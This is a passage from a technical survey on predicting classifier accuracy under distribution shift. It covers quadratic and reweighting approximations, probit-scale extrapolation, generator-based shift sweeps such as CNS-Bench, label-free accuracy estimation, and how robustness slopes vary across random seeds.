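In the simulation by Thams and colleagues, half the patients are sick. The log-odds of a test are $-1 + \delta$ for healthy patients and $1 + \delta$ for sick ones. Results follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean −0.5 for healthy patients or 0.5 for sick ones. The fixed model uses the result if there is one and otherwise relies on the absence of an order. With plentiful training data, it gives an untested patient a 27% chance of being sick, and a patient with result $L$ log-odds of $1 + L$. The average cross-entropy loss in each group follows from these figures:

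| | No test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 1.31 | 0.28 |
| Healthy | 0.31 | 1.08 |

A test makes the model much better on a sick patient and much worse on a healthy one, because the model treats the order itself as evidence of disease. Combining these losses with the testing rates gives the loss at each shift:

| $\delta$ | Testing rate, healthy | Testing rate, sick | True loss | Line | Quadratic |
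|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 27% | 0.692 | 0.590 | 0.754 |
| −1 | 12% | 50% | 0.600 | 0.564 | 0.605 |
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 82% | 0.534 | 0.524 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 0.549 | 0.511 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 73% | 95% | 0.600 | 0.485 | 0.649 |

The loss first falls slightly as testing increases, then rises. One unit less testing does as much harm as two units more. At $\delta = 0$, the testing rates for sick and healthy patients rise equally fast, and the benefit to sick patients (1.04 per extra test) exceeds the harm to healthy ones (0.77). At larger $\delta$, doctors already test nearly all the sick patients, so most of the extra tests go to healthy ones.

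A tester who measured only the slope would conclude that more testing improves this model's performance, and would forecast a loss of 0.485 at $\delta = 2$ instead of 0.600. The quadratic has the right shape but overestimates the harm at both ends. Thams and colleagues used it to search for the worst shift between −2 and 2, and correctly found that this was the largest fall in testing.

All of the curvature in this example comes from the choice of axis. As Thams and colleagues note, the expected loss is exactly linear in the two testing rates. With the losses above it is

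$$0.81 - 0.52\,q_{\text{sick}} + 0.38\,q_{\text{healthy}}.$$

A developer who can predict both rates at a new hospital doesn't need an approximation. Predicting only the overall testing rate is not enough, because the loss depends on which patients get the extra tests.

How much the curvature matters depends on which shifts are realistic. This model's accuracy is 75% on the original distribution and 16% in the worst case, where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do. If testing can only rise or fall for everyone together, and falls by at most 20 percentage points, the worst accuracy is 69%. Thams and colleagues recommend showing medical experts each worst case and tightening the limits on the shift until the result is plausible.

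### Thirty-one shifts at once

The same team tested the approximation on a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces. They used an image generator trained on CelebA so that they could create shifted data and measure the true accuracy under any shift. They drew attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick from a known probability model, then generated a face to match. The shift had 31 parameters, each of which changed the log-odds of one attribute for one combination of other attributes, such as baldness among older women. The size of the shift was the Euclidean length of the vector $\delta$.

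The team drew 100 validation sets of 1,000 images. For each set, they used the quadratic to find the most damaging shift of size 2, then generated new images to measure the true accuracy under that shift. Accuracy fell from 0.912 to 0.874 on average, while the estimate was 0.863. One typical shift raised the rate of baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered it among young men from 37.8% to 21.4%. This shift lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

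The team then repeated the search with larger limits on the size of the shift:

| Shift size | True accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Reweighting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| 4 | 0.812 | 0.798 | 0.795 |
| 6 | 0.736 | 0.711 | 0.715 |
| 8 | 0.681 | 0.601 | 0.658 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.466 | 0.625 |

Up to size 6, the quadratic is within 2.5 points of the true accuracy, even though it was estimated without any shifted images. At size 10 it is 18 points too low, because a parabola can't level off as the true accuracy does. Accuracy probably levels off because many attributes are by then nearly universal or nearly absent, so further changes in log-odds hardly affect the images.

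A straight line through the true accuracies at sizes 0 and 2 errs in the other direction. It gives 0.798 at size 6 and 0.722 at size 10, both too high by 6 or 7 points. (This is only a rough comparison with a sweep, because the search could choose a different direction at each size.)

### When reweighting works better

The last column of the table comes from importance sampling, which reweights the original examples. It has no approximation error, so its accuracy depends on how uneven the weights are. For a yes-or-no variable, the weight on an outcome cannot exceed 1 divided by its original probability. In the laboratory example, doctors test 27% of healthy patients, so each tested healthy patient can count at most 3.7 times. Thams and colleagues found that importance sampling stayed very close to the true loss in this example even for large shifts, while the quadratic approximation grew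 less accurate.

A shift in the mean of a normal variable is much harder. If $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and the shift moves its mean to $\delta$, the weight on an example is $\exp(\delta X - \delta^2/2)$, which has no upper limit. Thams and colleagues work out the variance of both estimators for the simple "loss" $\ell = X$, whose true mean is $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{var}_{\mathrm{IS}} = \frac{e^{\delta^2}(1 + 4\delta^2) - \delta^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{var}_{\mathrm{quad}} = \frac{1 + 5\delta^2 + \tfrac{15}{4}\delta^4}{n}.$$

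With 1,000 examples, the standard error at $\delta = 1$ is 0.11 for importance sampling and 0.10 for the quadratic. At $\delta = 3$, the standard errors are 17.3 and 0.59. The true value there is 3, so the importance-sampling estimate is too noisy to be useful.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of examples needed is roughly $\exp(D)$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the shifted distribution from the original, a measure of how different they are. For the normal shift, $D = \delta^2/2$, which gives about 90 examples at $\delta = 3$ and 270,000 at $\delta = 5$. The variance would suggest larger numbers because, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains, a few rare, enormous weights dominate it. The divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of those few. The estimate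 only starts to work at about $\exp(D)$ examples. Beyond that, Chatterjee and Diaconis's bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples.

Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. In a simulation by Thams and colleagues with a nonlinear relationship between the variables, the quadratic approximation, ordinary importance sampling and importance sampling with capped weights all underestimated the loss under the shift. The estimate with capped weights was further off than the quadratic approximation.

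Importance sampling is also a poor way to search for the worst shift. In the faces experiment, it estimated that the shifts of size 2 it selected would reduce accuracy to 0.821, but they reduced it only to 0.889. At size 10, it estimated 0.130 when the true accuracy was 0.596. Thams and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, in which the search settles on a $\delta$ where the estimate is noisy and happens to be low. Finding the shift with the quadratic and then estimating its effect by reweighting worked best, and they used this method for the last column of the table. Using a second validation set for the final estimate should remove the bias that the search introduces.

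### The probit scale

A tester with a few points from a sweep can also straighten the curve by transforming accuracy. Miller and colleagues point out that accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so it can follow a straight line only over a limited range. The probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. It maps an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2.

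For one simple case, the transformed relation is exactly linear. Let the label $y$ be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the input $x$ be normal with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so it is right when $y\,\theta^\top x > 0$. That quantity is normal with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\|\theta\|\sigma$, and so, as Miller and colleagues derive,

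$$A(0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\|\theta\|\sigma}\right).$$

Now let the shift move the two class means towards each other, replacing $\mu$ with $\mu - \delta v$ for a fixed direction $v$. The classifier stays the same, so

$$A(\delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu - \delta\,\theta^\top v}{\|\theta\|\sigma}\right) = \Phi(a - b\delta), \qquad a = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\|\theta\|\sigma}, \quad b = \frac{\theta^\top v}{\|\theta\|\sigma}.$$

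On the probit scale this is the line $a - b\delta$. Suppose $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and that the tester has measured accuracy at $\delta = 0$ and $\delta = 0.5$:

| $\delta$ | True accuracy | Raw line through the first two points | Quadratic at $\delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.937 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.889 | 0.869 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.801 | 0.653 |
| 3 | 0.159 | 0.713 | 0.329 |

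A line through the two raw accuracies forecasts 80% at $\delta = 2$, where the classifier's true accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. On the probit scale, the two measurements become 2 and 1.5, and the line through them gives 0 at $\delta = 2$, which converts back to the correct 50%. The distribution moves at a constant speed throughout. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) shows that when the mean of a normal distribution moves steadily in one direction, its Wasserstein distance from the starting point (the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other) grows in exact proportion to how far the mean has moved. So even a perfect measure of distance wouldn't make raw accuracy linear.

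The example assumes perfect measurements. If each of the two accuracies came from an independent test set of 1,000 examples, the forecast of 50% would have a standard error of about 14 points. The error is this large because the probit transform magnifies small errors when accuracy is near 100%, and because the forecast extrapolates to four times the tested distance. A test at $\delta = 1$ or 1.5 would improve the forecast far more than a better choice of curve.

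### No scale fits every shift

The probit scale straightens the curve in that example because the quantity $y\,\theta^\top x$ is normal and the shift lowers its mean by the same amount in both classes without changing its spread. If the quantity had a logistic distribution instead, the logit, $\log(A/(1-A))$, would straighten the curve. If it were uniform, raw accuracy would be linear until it reached 0 or 1.

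The direction of the shift matters as well. Suppose a badly calibrated sensor moves both class means in the same direction. One class approaches the decision boundary while the other moves away from it, so

$$A(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(a - b\delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(a + b\delta).$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, accuracy at $\delta = 2$ is 75%. Extrapolating a straight line from the accuracies at $\delta = 0$ and $\delta = 0.5$ predicts 88% on the probit scale and 92% on the raw scale.

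If the shift adds independent normal noise with $\delta$ times the original standard deviation, accuracy follows another curve, $\Phi(a/\sqrt{1+\delta^2})$, which approaches 50% but never goes below it. A probit line through the first two points would forecast 46% accuracy at $\delta = 5$, when the true figure is 65%. Plotting $1/\Phi^{-1}(A)^2$ against $\delta^2$ gives an exact straight line, but there would be little reason to try this without knowing that the shift was added noise.

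For a mixture shift, the probit transform makes linear extrapolation worse. Raw accuracy is exactly linear in the mixing proportion, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on one population and 60% on another has 79.5% accuracy on an even mix. A probit line through the first population and the even mix predicts 25% accuracy on the second population instead of 60%.

A plain probit line also has the wrong lower limit when a classifier ends up guessing. With ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, but the line's predicted accuracy approaches 0. Perception researchers have long dealt with this. *Learning to Observe* (2019), a paper on how well people detect changes to images, uses the psychometric function $\gamma + (1-\gamma)f(x)$, where $f$ is an S-shaped curve and $\gamma$ is the guess rate. A tester could fit the same form to a sweep, with $\gamma$ fixed at chance. But this wouldn't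 suit a classifier that relies heavily on a spurious feature, because its accuracy can fall below chance.

Most published support for the probit scale comes from plots of many models under one shift, and it doesn't single out the probit. On such plots, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports an $R^2$ for CIFAR-10 models of 0.981 with raw accuracy, 0.996 with the probit and 0.998 with the logit. The order was the same for ImageNet. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, argue that two line segments should also fit raw accuracies much better than a single line.

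One argument for the probit doesn't require a linear classifier. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) assumes that each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution, and that each classifier has a skill. The chance of a correct answer is a normal cumulative distribution function of skill minus difficulty. Under this model, a single classifier's accuracy is linear on the probit scale if every step of a sweep adds the same amount to the average difficulty without changing its spread. Blur or fog might behave roughly like that, but their severity levels may be unevenly spaced, so the tester has to check the fit at several of them.

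## What do measured sweeps of real classifiers look like?

In most published sweeps, accuracy keeps falling as the shift grows, often slowly at first and then faster. Whether the points lie on a straight line depends largely on which quantity is on the horizontal axis.

To sweep the amount of snow in photographs, a tester has to produce new images for every step, because no formula gives the distribution of photographs with twice as much snow. One way is to vary a setting of a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images.

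### Moving through a generator's latent space

In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator whose input, the latent code, has as many numbers as the image has pixel values (3,072 for a small colour image). Each code gives one image, and changing the code slightly changes the image slightly. They took training images from one region of the code space and test images from another, for pictures resembling CIFAR-10 and for ten ImageNet classes.

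They changed the test region in three ways. In the "extend" shift, the training codes come from half of a sphere, and the test region extends past the edge of that half by a chosen angle. In the "overlap" shift, the test region stays the same size but rotates away from the training region. In the "truncation" shift, the training codes follow a normal distribution with a small spread, and the test codes have a larger spread.

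Friedman and Chowers define the intensity of a shift as the share of the shifted support that lies outside the training support:

$$\mathcal{I} = 1 - \frac{|\mathrm{supp}(p_{\text{train}}) \cap \mathrm{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|}{|\mathrm{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|}.$$

For two half-spheres at an angle $\theta$ to each other, the intensity is $\theta/180°$, so a quarter turn gives 0.5. The definition works less well for truncation. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with a 1% larger radius has about $10^{13}$ times the volume, so even a tiny increase in spread takes the intensity almost to 1.

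Intensity is also impossible to calculate from a finite set of images. As a substitute, Friedman and Chowers find the closest training image to each shifted image and average the distances:

$$\mathrm{1NN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i, t_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the training image closest to the shifted image $x_i$, and $d$ is the distance between them.

They fit a line to the change in accuracy against this distance and call its slope the robustness slope. A slope of zero means the shift does not reduce accuracy.

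Every ordinarily trained classifier lost accuracy under all three shifts, although the images hardly look different to a person. On the CIFAR-10 versions, the drop in raw accuracy was "mostly" a linear function of the nearest-neighbour distance. The evidence for this is a plot that pools many models, with one line for those trained with augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and a steeper line for those trained without it. A pooled plot can look straight even if the curves of individual models bend, so it is weaker evidence than a good fit for each model would be. Friedman and Chowers do not claim that accuracy is linear in the intensity or the angle.

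Augmentation slowed the decline in accuracy for every model tested on the extend shift, but accuracy still fell by around 10%. Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference to ResNet20, a small convolutional network. Training it on images from the whole latent space removed the drop, as expected, because the "shifted" images then fell within the region covered by the training data. On the overlap shift, ResNet20 was more robust than a vision transformer and two other models with fewer built-in assumptions about images.

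### Snow, fog and cartoons at a chosen strength

A direction in latent space has no obvious meaning, so a slope along it is hard to relate to any particular deployment. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built sweeps along 14 shifts that people can name: eight visual styles, such as cartoon and painting, and six weather conditions, such as snow and fog. They started from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each combination of shift and object class. The generator's weights are then

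$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}},$$

where the scale $s$ is the shift parameter. Raising $s$ while keeping the same random seed adds more snow to roughly the same picture. The team switched the adapter on only for the last 75% of the generation steps, after the layout of the image had formed.

The benchmark has about 32,000 images at each of six scales, covering 100 ImageNet classes. The team tested more than 40 classifiers on it. These are the average accuracies of three of them over all 14 shifts:

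| Scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

All three curves are nearly flat up to scale 1 and then steepen. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, is the worst of the three on unshifted images and the best at scale 2. Rankings can also change within a single shift. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures at low scales and more at high ones. A developer who compares models at only one severity may therefore choose the wrong model for a different severity.

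Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest scale at which the classifier gets it wrong. If images stay misclassified beyond their failure points, the fall in accuracy between two scales equals the share of images whose failure points lie between them, so accuracy is linear in the scale only if the failure points are evenly spread. Failures built up gradually for snow but clustered around scale 1.5 for the cartoon style, possibly because classifiers began to label the pictures "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. The pattern also depended on the model. Under the painting style, failures rose gradually for the transformer DeiT3 but jumped at scale 1.5 for ConvNeXt.

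At high scales, the generator sometimes produces images that no longer show the intended object. Counting these as classifier errors makes the accuracy curve too steep, while filtering out hard but valid images makes it too flat. The team tested two filters against hand-labelled images. The first used only CLIP's score for how well each image matched its caption. It removed 90% of the invalid images but also 36% of the valid ones, and the measured accuracy drop was too small. The second also compared each image with its unshifted version. It removed 88% of the invalid images and 12% of the valid ones, and the resulting curve was close to the one from hand-labelled data.

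### How the horizontal axis can bend a line

The ResNet-50 accuracies in the table follow a curve when plotted against the scale $s$, and the best straight line misses them by up to 3.3 points. When plotted against $s^2$, the same six accuracies lie within 0.7 points of a straight line, hardly more than the table's rounding error.

If the tester had stopped at scale 1.5, a line fitted to the first four accuracies against $s$ would have given a forecast of 82% accuracy at scale 2.5. Fitting against $s^2$ would have given 75%, closer to the true figure of 72%.

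As with the severity levels of ImageNet-C, equal steps in $s$ need not add equal amounts of snow. But no theory supports $s^2$ either, and it looks good here partly because it was chosen after seeing the results. Using $s^2$ would not have helped with another classifier that Dünkel and colleagues trained on ten object categories. That classifier's accuracy stayed around 95% up to a weather scale of 1.5 and began to fall only at 2, so the first four points gave no sign of the drop on either axis.

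Angles and distances can disagree in the same way. In the overlap shift of Friedman and Chowers, each code lies halfway between a random point on a sphere and a fixed direction, which turns by an angle $\theta$ to create the shift. In 3,072 dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to one another. On a sphere of radius 1, the distance from a shifted code to the nearest training code is therefore roughly

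$$\sqrt{2 - \cos\theta}.$$

This equals 1.00 at 0°, 1.06 at 30°, 1.22 at 60° and 1.41 at 90°. The last 30° add almost three times as much distance as the first 30°. If accuracy fell in a straight line with this distance, it would barely fall at first when plotted against the angle. (Friedman and Chowers measured distances between images, not codes, and the generator may stretch some distances more than others.)

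### Estimating accuracy from distance, without labels

A tester can compute a measured distance for data from a real deployment, even without labels, which isn't possible for a setting such as $s$. In principle, the tester can then estimate accuracy on those data from a line fitted to accuracy against distance on synthetic test sets.

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, tried this with one classifier of handwritten digits and another of everyday objects. They made thousands of test sets from held-out images by replacing the backgrounds and applying random combinations of changes, such as rotation and altered brightness. The objects stayed the same, so the original labels still applied and the team could measure accuracy on every set. For the horizontal axis, they used the Fréchet distance,

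$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_0 - \mu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma - 2(\Sigma_0\Sigma)^{1/2}\big),$$

which compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a test set's features with those of the training set. The features are the numbers in the classifier's second-to-last layer.

Accuracy and distance had a rank correlation of about −0.91 for both classifiers. The team then used the fitted lines to estimate accuracy on five real datasets. They also trained a neural network to make the same estimates from the distance together with the feature means and covariances:

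| Dataset | True accuracy | Line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (objects) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech (objects) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The line predicted accuracy about 14 points too low on both USPS and Caltech. Deng and Zheng attribute the Caltech error to its plain backgrounds, which make objects easy to recognise but also make the images very different from the cluttered training scenes. The distance is therefore large even though the classifier does well. The additional statistics probably helped because the distance alone doesn't show whether a shift makes images harder or easier to classify.

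A high rank correlation also doesn't imply a straight line, because it measures only whether two quantities rank the test sets in the same order. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested a ResNet-50 on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between Fréchet distance and error was 0.964, but a straight-line fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.858. There was also scatter, with two test sets at nearly equal distances (223.36 and 224.04) having accuracies of 61% and 47%.

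Xie and colleagues replaced the distance with a "dispersion score", which groups the test images by predicted class and measures how far apart the groups are in the classifier's features. For the same network and test sets, $R^2$ rose to 0.987. Changing the axis again made the relation more linear, and the new score requires no comparison with the training data.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, examined whether such lines carry over to new kinds of shift. They fitted regressions on some synthetic corruptions of ImageNet and tested them on others. With Fréchet distance as the horizontal axis, the average error was 3.9 points, compared with 33 points from assuming that accuracy would not change. On natural shifts, such as sketches of the ImageNet objects, Fréchet distance did worse than taking the network's average confidence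 as its accuracy, which had an error of 9.2 points. The best method used the fall in average confidence between the original and the new data as the horizontal axis, and had an error of 5.0 points. Even this method was off by 39 points on a set of photographs selected to fool classifiers.

Most later work has stopped using distance to predict accuracy. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, say the link between the two is often inconsistent. They compared 12 measures based on a classifier's predictions and found that the best ones were high when the classifier was confident and its predictions were spread over many classes. Spread matters because a failing classifier can confidently assign almost everything to a few classes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a second, general-purpose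 model as a reference, because a classifier's own biases get worse under shift. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on many pairs of shift measurements and accuracies, then adapts it to a new dataset with a few labelled examples.

Leest and colleagues point out that methods that estimate accuracy without labels usually assume the relation between inputs and labels, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. If that relation changes, accuracy can fall without any change in the inputs.

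### A sweep that changes only the labels

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a sweep of this kind in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. Their classifier uses answers to a survey of technology workers to predict whether a person has sought treatment for a mental health condition. The most important input is whether the person's mental health interferes with work.

The team fitted a causal model to the survey, with an equation for each variable in terms of its causes, and used it to simulate new respondents. They then imagined that people would increasingly rely on self-help, so that interference with work would be less likely to lead to treatment. In the equation for treatment, they replaced the coefficient $\beta$ on interference with

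$$\beta' = (1 + \delta)\,\beta$$

and lowered $\delta$ from 0 to −0.5 in 20 steps, which halved the strength of the effect. With 500 simulated people at each setting, precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69 and accuracy from 0.79 to 0.70.

A straight line fits this sweep well. The best-fit line for accuracy falls by 10.5 points over the whole range, and the 21 measurements typically lie within 1.5 points of it. Sampling noise alone could explain that scatter, since the standard error for samples of 500 is about 1.9 points. But with so much noise, a moderate curve would fit equally well.

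The noise also makes it hard to say where the classifier starts to fail. Lafrance and colleagues set a minimum precision of 0.70 and estimated from a moving average that precision would cross it at $\delta \approx -0.35$. When they repeated the simulation 50 times, the 95% interval for the crossing ran from −0.44 to −0.21. In the run with 500 people per step, precision dipped to 0.683 at −0.15 but was 0.717 at −0.35. A line fitted to all 21 precision values crosses 0.70 at about −0.30, and this estimate is less sensitive to a single unlucky sample than the first crossing is.

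The sweep depends on the causal model being roughly right, but the estimated crossing stayed between −0.30 and −0.40 under three other causal graphs, including one with a deliberately implausible link. The choice of mechanism mattered more. When the effects of four other important inputs were weakened by up to half, precision never fell below the threshold for long enough to count as a failure.

In the causal model, treatment does not affect any of the other answers, so the inputs have the same distribution at every step. Standard drift monitors compare new inputs with old ones, so they have nothing to detect. One monitor, which checks how well a few combined variables can reconstruct the data, never raised an alarm. Another, which takes the largest divergence across the 22 inputs, raised false alarms at 14 of the 21 settings because of sampling noise, including at $\delta = -0.1$, where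 precision was highest. If the horizontal axis were the distance between old and new inputs, all 21 points would lie at zero apart from that noise, and no line through them could forecast the loss of accuracy.

A monitor that uses the true labels can detect the change, but only once the labels arrive. Lafrance and colleagues simulated one that raised an alarm when precision had fallen by more than 5 points. With immediate labels, it first raised an alarm at $\delta = -0.15$. With labels a month late, it still hadn't raised one by the time the effect had halved.

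## How is the relation fitted across random seeds?

A developer trains several copies of a classifier that differ only in the random seed, tests each one across a range of shift values, and estimates both the average line and how much the lines vary between copies. A single copy is enough if the developer will deploy that exact copy, but underspecification makes its line a poor predictor of another copy's.

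### Why one trained model is not enough

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. Many pairs of values give the same growth rate and fit the early case counts equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value for $D$.

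The random seed has a similar effect on a neural network. The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. They tested every copy on ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, a crowdsourced collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings. These are the mean accuracies, in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies:

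| Test set | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.11 | 86.2 ± 0.09 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies vary over 20 times as much in accuracy on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their accuracies on pixelated images are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 would differ by about 11 points. Accuracy varies much less under brightness changes and on ObjectNet, so how much the seed matters depends heavily on the shift.

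Copies that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on another. The 95% intervals for the correlations between corruptions all included zero, although 50 copies are too few to rule out a correlation of 0.2. A developer therefore can't use a copy's slope for pixelation to predict its slope for motion blur.

These tests used only the highest severity, so they are not sweeps. If accuracy fell in a straight line from the clean images to level 5, the ResNet-50 slopes for pixelation would average −11.2 points per level, with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

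A theoretical result from D'Amour and colleagues suggests how copies with equal accuracy can have different slopes. They analysed a network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the second layer's are trained. In the limit of a very large network and dataset, copies with different random weights have the same in-distribution error. But for any one copy, some small shift in the mean of the inputs roughly triples its error while hardly affecting another copy's.

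### A hundred BERT models

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each network 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. They compared each model's score for "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" with its score for "a doctor is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. For each model, they plotted the difference between the two scores against the percentage of women in the profession and fitted a line. A model that ignores gender gives a flat line, and a steeper slope means the model relies more on gender. The horizontal axis is a property of the profession, not a shift parameter, but the fitting problem is the same.

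The team plotted two models whose slopes clearly differed. Across all 100 models, the correlation between the score difference and the percentage of women ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Performance on the original task varied much less, and the models' similarity scores correlated with human ones at 0.87 to 0.90.

Each set of 20 models shares a pretrained network, so the 100 models are not independent samples. The $F$ statistic, which compares the variation between pretrainings with the variation within them, was 9.66 for reliance on gender. With 20 fine-tunings per pretraining, the variance due to the pretraining seed is $(9.66-1)/20 \approx 0.43$ times the variance due to the fine-tuning seed, or about 30% of the total. The average of the 100 models is therefore about as precise as the average of 15 models that each had their own pretraining. A developer can ignore the variation between pretrainings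 only if they will keep fine-tuning the same pretrained network.

### The random-slope model

The usual statistical model for such data gives every seed its own line. The measured performance of seed $s$ at shift $\delta$ is

$$y_{s\delta} = a_s + b_s\,\delta + \varepsilon_{s\delta},$$

where $a_s$ is the copy's in-distribution accuracy, $b_s$ is its robustness slope and $\varepsilon_{s\delta}$ is measurement noise. Since the developer picks seeds arbitrarily, $a_s$ and $b_s$ are random draws from the distribution of models that the training procedure can return. Write $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for their means. The variance of true performance across seeds at a fixed shift is

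$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((a-\bar a) + \delta(b-\bar b)\big)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a) + 2\delta\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) + \delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b).$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent, and $a$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 points and $b$ of 2 points per unit of shift. The copies are nearly indistinguishable at $\delta = 0$. At $\delta = 3$, the standard deviation across copies is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 3^2 \times 2^2} \approx 6$ points, and the average of 20 copies has a standard error of $6/\sqrt{20} \approx 1.3$ points. More copies would make the average more precise, but a single copy would still typically be about 6 points away from it.

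A positive covariance means that copies with higher in-distribution accuracy also lose less accuracy under shift, so the lines spread apart faster. With a negative covariance, the lines converge until $\delta = -\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)/\mathrm{Var}(b)$ and then spread apart. The covariance hardly matters in this example because $a$ varies so little. Even a perfect positive or negative correlation between $a$ and $b$ would only change the standard deviation at $\delta = 3$ to 6.1 or 5.9, respectively. This is typical of underspecification, where in-distribution accuracy is almost constant across copies and nearly all the variation at large shifts comes from the slopes.

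Some measurements agree with the model's prediction that copies spread apart as the shift grows. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested methods for estimating how uncertain a language model is, and found that variance across seeds increased under larger shifts while the overall pattern of decline stayed the same. The spread can't keep growing, because accuracy can't fall below zero. ResNet-50 copies vary less on low-contrast images than on pixelated ones, possibly because their accuracy on low-contrast images is only 9%.

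### Pooled regression, separate lines and mixed-effects models

Pooled regression ignores the seeds and fits one line to all the points. If the tester measures every copy at the same shifts, the average line is correct, but the standard errors are wrong because the method treats all the points as independent. In the example, if the tester measures 20 copies at $\delta = 0$, 1 and 2, with noise of 0.3 points per measurement, pooled regression gives the forecast at $\delta = 3$ a standard error of about 0.9 points instead of 1.3. Measuring the same copies at 30 shifts over the same range lowers the reported standard error to 0.3, but the true one is still 1.3 because there are no new copies.

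Pooled regression is even less suitable for predicting a new copy. It assumes that points scatter equally around the line at every shift, but here they scatter more at larger shifts. Its 95% interval for a new copy at $\delta = 3$ would be about ±5.5 points, but only about 62% of new copies would fall inside it.

Fitting one line per seed avoids these errors. The tester extrapolates each copy's line to $\delta = 3$ and treats the 20 forecasts as 20 independent observations. This automatically allows for any covariance between $a$ and $b$. However, the fitted slopes vary more than the true ones, because each contains some measurement noise:

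$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b_s) = \mathrm{Var}(b) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum(\delta - \bar\delta)^2}.$$

With noise of $\sigma = 2$ points and shifts of 0, 1 and 2, the fitted slopes would have a standard deviation of 2.4 instead of 2.

A mixed-effects model estimates the average line, the variances of $a$ and $b$, their covariance and the noise all at once. It usually assumes that $a$ and $b$ are jointly normal. Its estimate for each copy is a compromise between that copy's own data and the average of all the copies. If every copy had the same known accuracy at $\delta = 0$, the weight on the copy's own slope would be

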